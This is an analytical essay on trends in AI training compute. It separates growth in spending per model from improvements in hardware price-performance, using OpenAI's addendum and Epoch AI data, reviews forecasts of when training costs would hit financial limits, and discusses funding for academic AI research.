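The addendum contains no figures for money, but its two doubling times allow an inference about spending. The compute that goes into a model equals the money spent on computing multiplied by the number of operations that each dollar buys. Yearly growth multiplies in the same way:

growth in training compute = growth in spending per model × growth in price-performance

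Training compute is, by definition, spending multiplied by compute per dollar. Before 2012, training compute grew about as fast as hardware improved, so spending per model must have stayed roughly flat. Since then, compute has grown much faster than hardware has improved, so the difference must come from spending on more chips for each run or more time on them. The weak point is the comparison with hardware before 2012, because the addendum uses Moore's law, which describes transistor counts rather than compute per dollar.

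### Spending per model before 2012

Price-performance follows transistor counts only if chips cost the same from one generation to the next and computing speed grows in proportion to the number of transistors. Direct figures on price-performance are scarce, but Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser gathered some for a 2022 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), titled *AI and Compute* like OpenAI's post. According to their sources, the compute a dollar buys has doubled every 2.3 years on average since the 1940s.

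If training compute doubled every two years from 1959 to 2012, spending per model rose by about 5% a year, or 11-fold over the whole period. That is very slow compared with the growth that followed, but the estimate is highly uncertain. The 95% interval that Sevilla and colleagues give for the early doubling time implies anything from a 2% annual fall in spending to a 21% annual rise.

The inference works best for the later part of the era. Compute in Epoch AI's table doubled about every 15 months from 1987 to 2009. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) cites a tenfold gain in price-performance every four years over the previous quarter-century, or one doubling about every 14 months. At those rates, spending per model hardly changed. Before 1987, compute doubled only about every five years. If hardware was improving at its long-run average rate, spending per model fell by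 about 15% a year. That would fit Moravec's account of shrinking budgets, although data on 14 widely scattered systems can't establish it.

The result also depends on the doubling time assumed for Moore's law. Five months before the addendum, its co-author Jack Clark still used 18 months in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2019). If price-performance had doubled that fast, spending per model would have fallen about 450-fold during the first era.

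### Hardware and money since 2012

Price-performance began improving more slowly just as training compute began growing faster. Lohn and Musser put the doubling time of price-performance at three to five years for the decade before 2022, and Carey cites a recent rate of tenfold every 12 years. Over the five and a half years covered by the 2018 post, hardware would have improved 7-fold under the two-year version of Moore's law but only about 3-fold at Carey's rate. For compute to rise 300,000-fold, spending would have had to grow 43,000-fold in the first case and about 100,000-fold in the second, so using Moore's law in place of price-performance understates the role of spending.

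These rates may understate how quickly hardware for AI has improved. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 offered only 5% more full-precision operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor, according to Lohn and Musser. But neural networks can work with less precise numbers, and chips designed for this trained them two to three times faster than in 2017. OpenAI's method counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the gain appears in the data as a lower cost per operation.

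Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, has an estimate for each part of the equation:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Training cost | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 21 months |

The last two growth rates multiply to 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in the first row. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 76% of the growth (log 3.5 ÷ [log 3.5 + log 1.49]), and better value for money accounts for the rest.

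The match is partly luck, because the chip figure starts three years later than the compute figure and its gains were uneven. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Still, the addendum's comparison leads to the same result without price data. If hardware had improved by 41% a year since 2020, the rate at which compute grew in the first era, fivefold annual growth in compute would have required spending to grow by 5 ÷ 1.41, or 3.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for growth in training cost. If budgets stayed flat and chips kept improving at their current rate, compute would double about every 21 months, almost exactly the rate that Sevilla and colleagues found before 2010.

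In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked at hardware instead of dollars. It fitted trends to three components of compute across 63 models published since 2018, each among the ten largest by compute when it appeared. The speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training 1.53-fold. Chip speed doubled every two years, the same pace as in the first era, while more chips and longer runs supplied about 73% of the growth. Together the three rates give growth of only 3.6-fold a year, compared with the 4.2-fold measured for compute, because many models lack data on at least one component. Epoch AI also found that utilisation improved by about 10% a year, based on only 22 models.

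### Why spending stayed low for so long

Sastry and his co-authors suggested limits on how much compute researchers could use for those results, and their willingness to spend on larger experiments, as two probable causes of the pattern in OpenAI's data. Compute figures can't separate the two, because a laboratory that couldn't make use of a second computer would look the same on the chart as one that couldn't afford it.

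Other evidence supports both explanations. Moravec blamed tight budgets, but he also gained little from a parallel supercomputer when he had one. But a 2007 language model that used 1,500 processors suggests that some tasks could use far more compute than most projects did.

The two causes also reinforce each other, since few people will pay for compute that doesn't improve results, and AlexNet gave researchers a reason to pay. In his testimony, Clark argued that AI had become "good enough" to deploy, which made investment sensible for many more organisations. He also concluded that larger economic forces could change the growth, since it depended on spending. The addendum doesn't draw this conclusion.

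### Could the growth last?

In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez saw plenty of room for more spending. The largest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Most neural-network computing was used to run trained models, so companies could move existing chips to training. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. In the 2019 addendum, OpenAI was "very uncertain" about the future but saw many reasons for growth to continue. Brockman had been more confident in 2018, when, according to Carey, he told a House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years on proven hardware.

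Carey calculated when the money would run out:

1. The largest experiment, AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million.
2. Compute grew about tenfold a year and price-performance tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
3. A technology company could spend at most about $20 billion on one experiment, a limit that the trend would reach in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
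4. The US government could spend perhaps 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, which would add a year or so.
5. Specialised chips that made computing 1,000 times cheaper would add another three to four years.

(Carey's formula inverts the growth rate of compute by mistake. The corrected range is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings each limit forward by a few months.)

In December 2018, Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's finding suggested lower returns to compute than people had assumed. AI's achievements up to then were already known, so if they had taken more compute than people thought, each unit of compute had produced less progress. Researchers in other fields, such as drug development, treat fast-rising inputs as a bad sign. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, whereas many people had taken the finding as a sign that very capable systems would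 arrive sooner.

The main counterargument is that some fixed amount of compute, such as the amount estimated to match the human brain, might be nearly enough for general intelligence. Faster growth in compute would then bring general intelligence closer, whatever the returns had been so far. Garfinkel thought this case very difficult to make convincingly.

Most of the apparent pause in the growth of training compute after October 2017 comes from counting AlphaGo Zero's self-play. With OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the record less than doubled between then and the start of 2021, when GPT-3 held it at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 3.4-month rate, it would have doubled 11 times. If self-play is excluded, an image network held the record in Epoch AI's table in May 2018, at 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, and the record then doubled five times in just over two years to reach GPT-3's level.

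Lohn and Musser repeated Carey's exercise in January 2022. At Google's cloud prices, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450. On their version of OpenAI's trend line, training the largest model would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than US GDP. Cheaper computing would delay that last date by less than a year, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two.

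They offered this as proof that the trend had to break, probably within two or three years, and suspected that it already had. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with the 20,000 on their trend line. Elsewhere in the brief, they describe the 3.4-month doubling as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but their figure of a 600,000-fold rise since AlexNet implies a doubling time of 4.8 months.

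The sceptics were right about the 3.4-month rate. The largest model in Epoch AI's table by April 2022, Google's PaLM, used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of what a 3.4-month doubling from AlexNet would give. Brockman's forecast had failed before its five years were up. By the end of June 2026, no model had cost anything close to US GDP. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing in the third quarter of 2026, about 0.03% of a $30 trillion economy.

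But compute kept growing faster than hardware improved, settling at a doubling time of 5.2 months. If hardware improves at its first-era rate, sustaining that pace requires spending to grow about 3.5-fold a year, compared with about 8-fold for a doubling time of 3.4 months. If the cost of a run has risen 3.5-fold a year from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020, it reaches Carey's $20 billion limit in early 2027 and his $200 billion limit in late 2028. Carey guesses that Google's own chips cost it a tenth of cloud prices, which would make both dates nearly two years later for Google.

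Slower growth has delayed the financial limit but not removed it. Epoch AI thinks current trends will probably continue through 2030, but the supply of chips is growing more slowly than training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and the capacity of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year. Training runs that grow fivefold a year must therefore use a rising share of the world's chips or last longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

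Garfinkel's prediction about progress has been less accurate than the predictions about cost. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

### From AlexNet to Grok 4

A projection over 13 years shows how much the choice of doubling time matters. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP in September 2012.

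| Doubling time from AlexNet onwards | Projected compute in July 2025 (FLOP) | Grok 4 compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (first era) | 4 × 10^19 | about 13 million times more |
| 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues) | 6 × 10^25 | 8 times more |
| 3.4 months (addendum) | 2 × 10^31 | about 40,000 times less |

Grok 4 used about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet, which is 30 doublings, or one every 5.1 months. If price-performance had doubled every two years, flat budgets would have produced roughly the result in the first row, so nearly all of the billionfold rise came from spending.

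AlexNet is a high starting point because it used a lot of compute for its time. Lohn and Musser's trend line is nearly 40 times lower at that date. Extending their line to July 2025 still gives about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times Grok 4's training compute.

At least one larger training run was known by late 2026. Michael Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is 31 doublings above AlexNet, or one doubling every five to five and a half months.

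The same source gives a 50-million-fold rise since GPT-1 in 2018, or a doubling every 3.8 months. This is close to the addendum's rate, but it is measured from a small model. The model that held the compute record the month before GPT-1 had used nearly 500 times as much compute.

GPT-6 Astra used only about twice as much compute as Grok 4. At 5.2 months per doubling, compute would have doubled almost three times between July 2025 and October 2026. This gap is weak evidence of a slowdown, because developers often keep training compute secret and may put their effort elsewhere. For example, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on further training a smaller model.

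### Funding for academic research

The addendum ends by suggesting that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research, because some kinds of it were becoming more computationally intensive and therefore more expensive. Clark had also argued for this funding in his testimony, so that universities would be better equipped to study how AI systems fail, including through bias and badly specified goals. He asked for new money that did not come out of other research.

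The split between hardware and spending strengthens this advice. During the first era, a university with a constant budget could roughly keep up with headline results, because the growth in compute came from better hardware. When the cost of the largest runs rises 3.5-fold a year, the same budget falls behind by that factor each year.

Universities have fallen behind industry. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) reported that many industry models were more than 50 times larger than academic ones. New PhDs in AI were equally likely to join universities or companies in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70% went to the private sector. In 2021, according to the MIT Sloan School of Management, US agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, and Google spent as much on a single project.

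The think tank Brookings argues in an analysis that universities can't simply leave the largest models to industry, because basic and applied research are too closely linked in AI. For example, Google's researchers invented the transformer, and companies put it into products almost immediately.

The US government set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would offer researchers computing, data, educational tools and support. Lohn and Musser doubted that the resource could match the compute of the major research centres. They recommended also spending on technical training and encouraging companies to let vetted researchers use their largest models. These measures would help researchers study existing models, but they wouldn't let a university train a comparable one.

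The University of Chicago's computer science department has warned that federal budget cuts threaten a funding system that put over $1 billion into academic work on parallel computing and AI hardware from the 1980s onwards. In March 2026 the blog of Granted AI, a commercial vendor, listed $320 million for the Genesis Mission, an AI programme in the US national laboratories. It also listed planned National Science Foundation grants of up to $50 million a year per team. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $320 million on computing in about three days.
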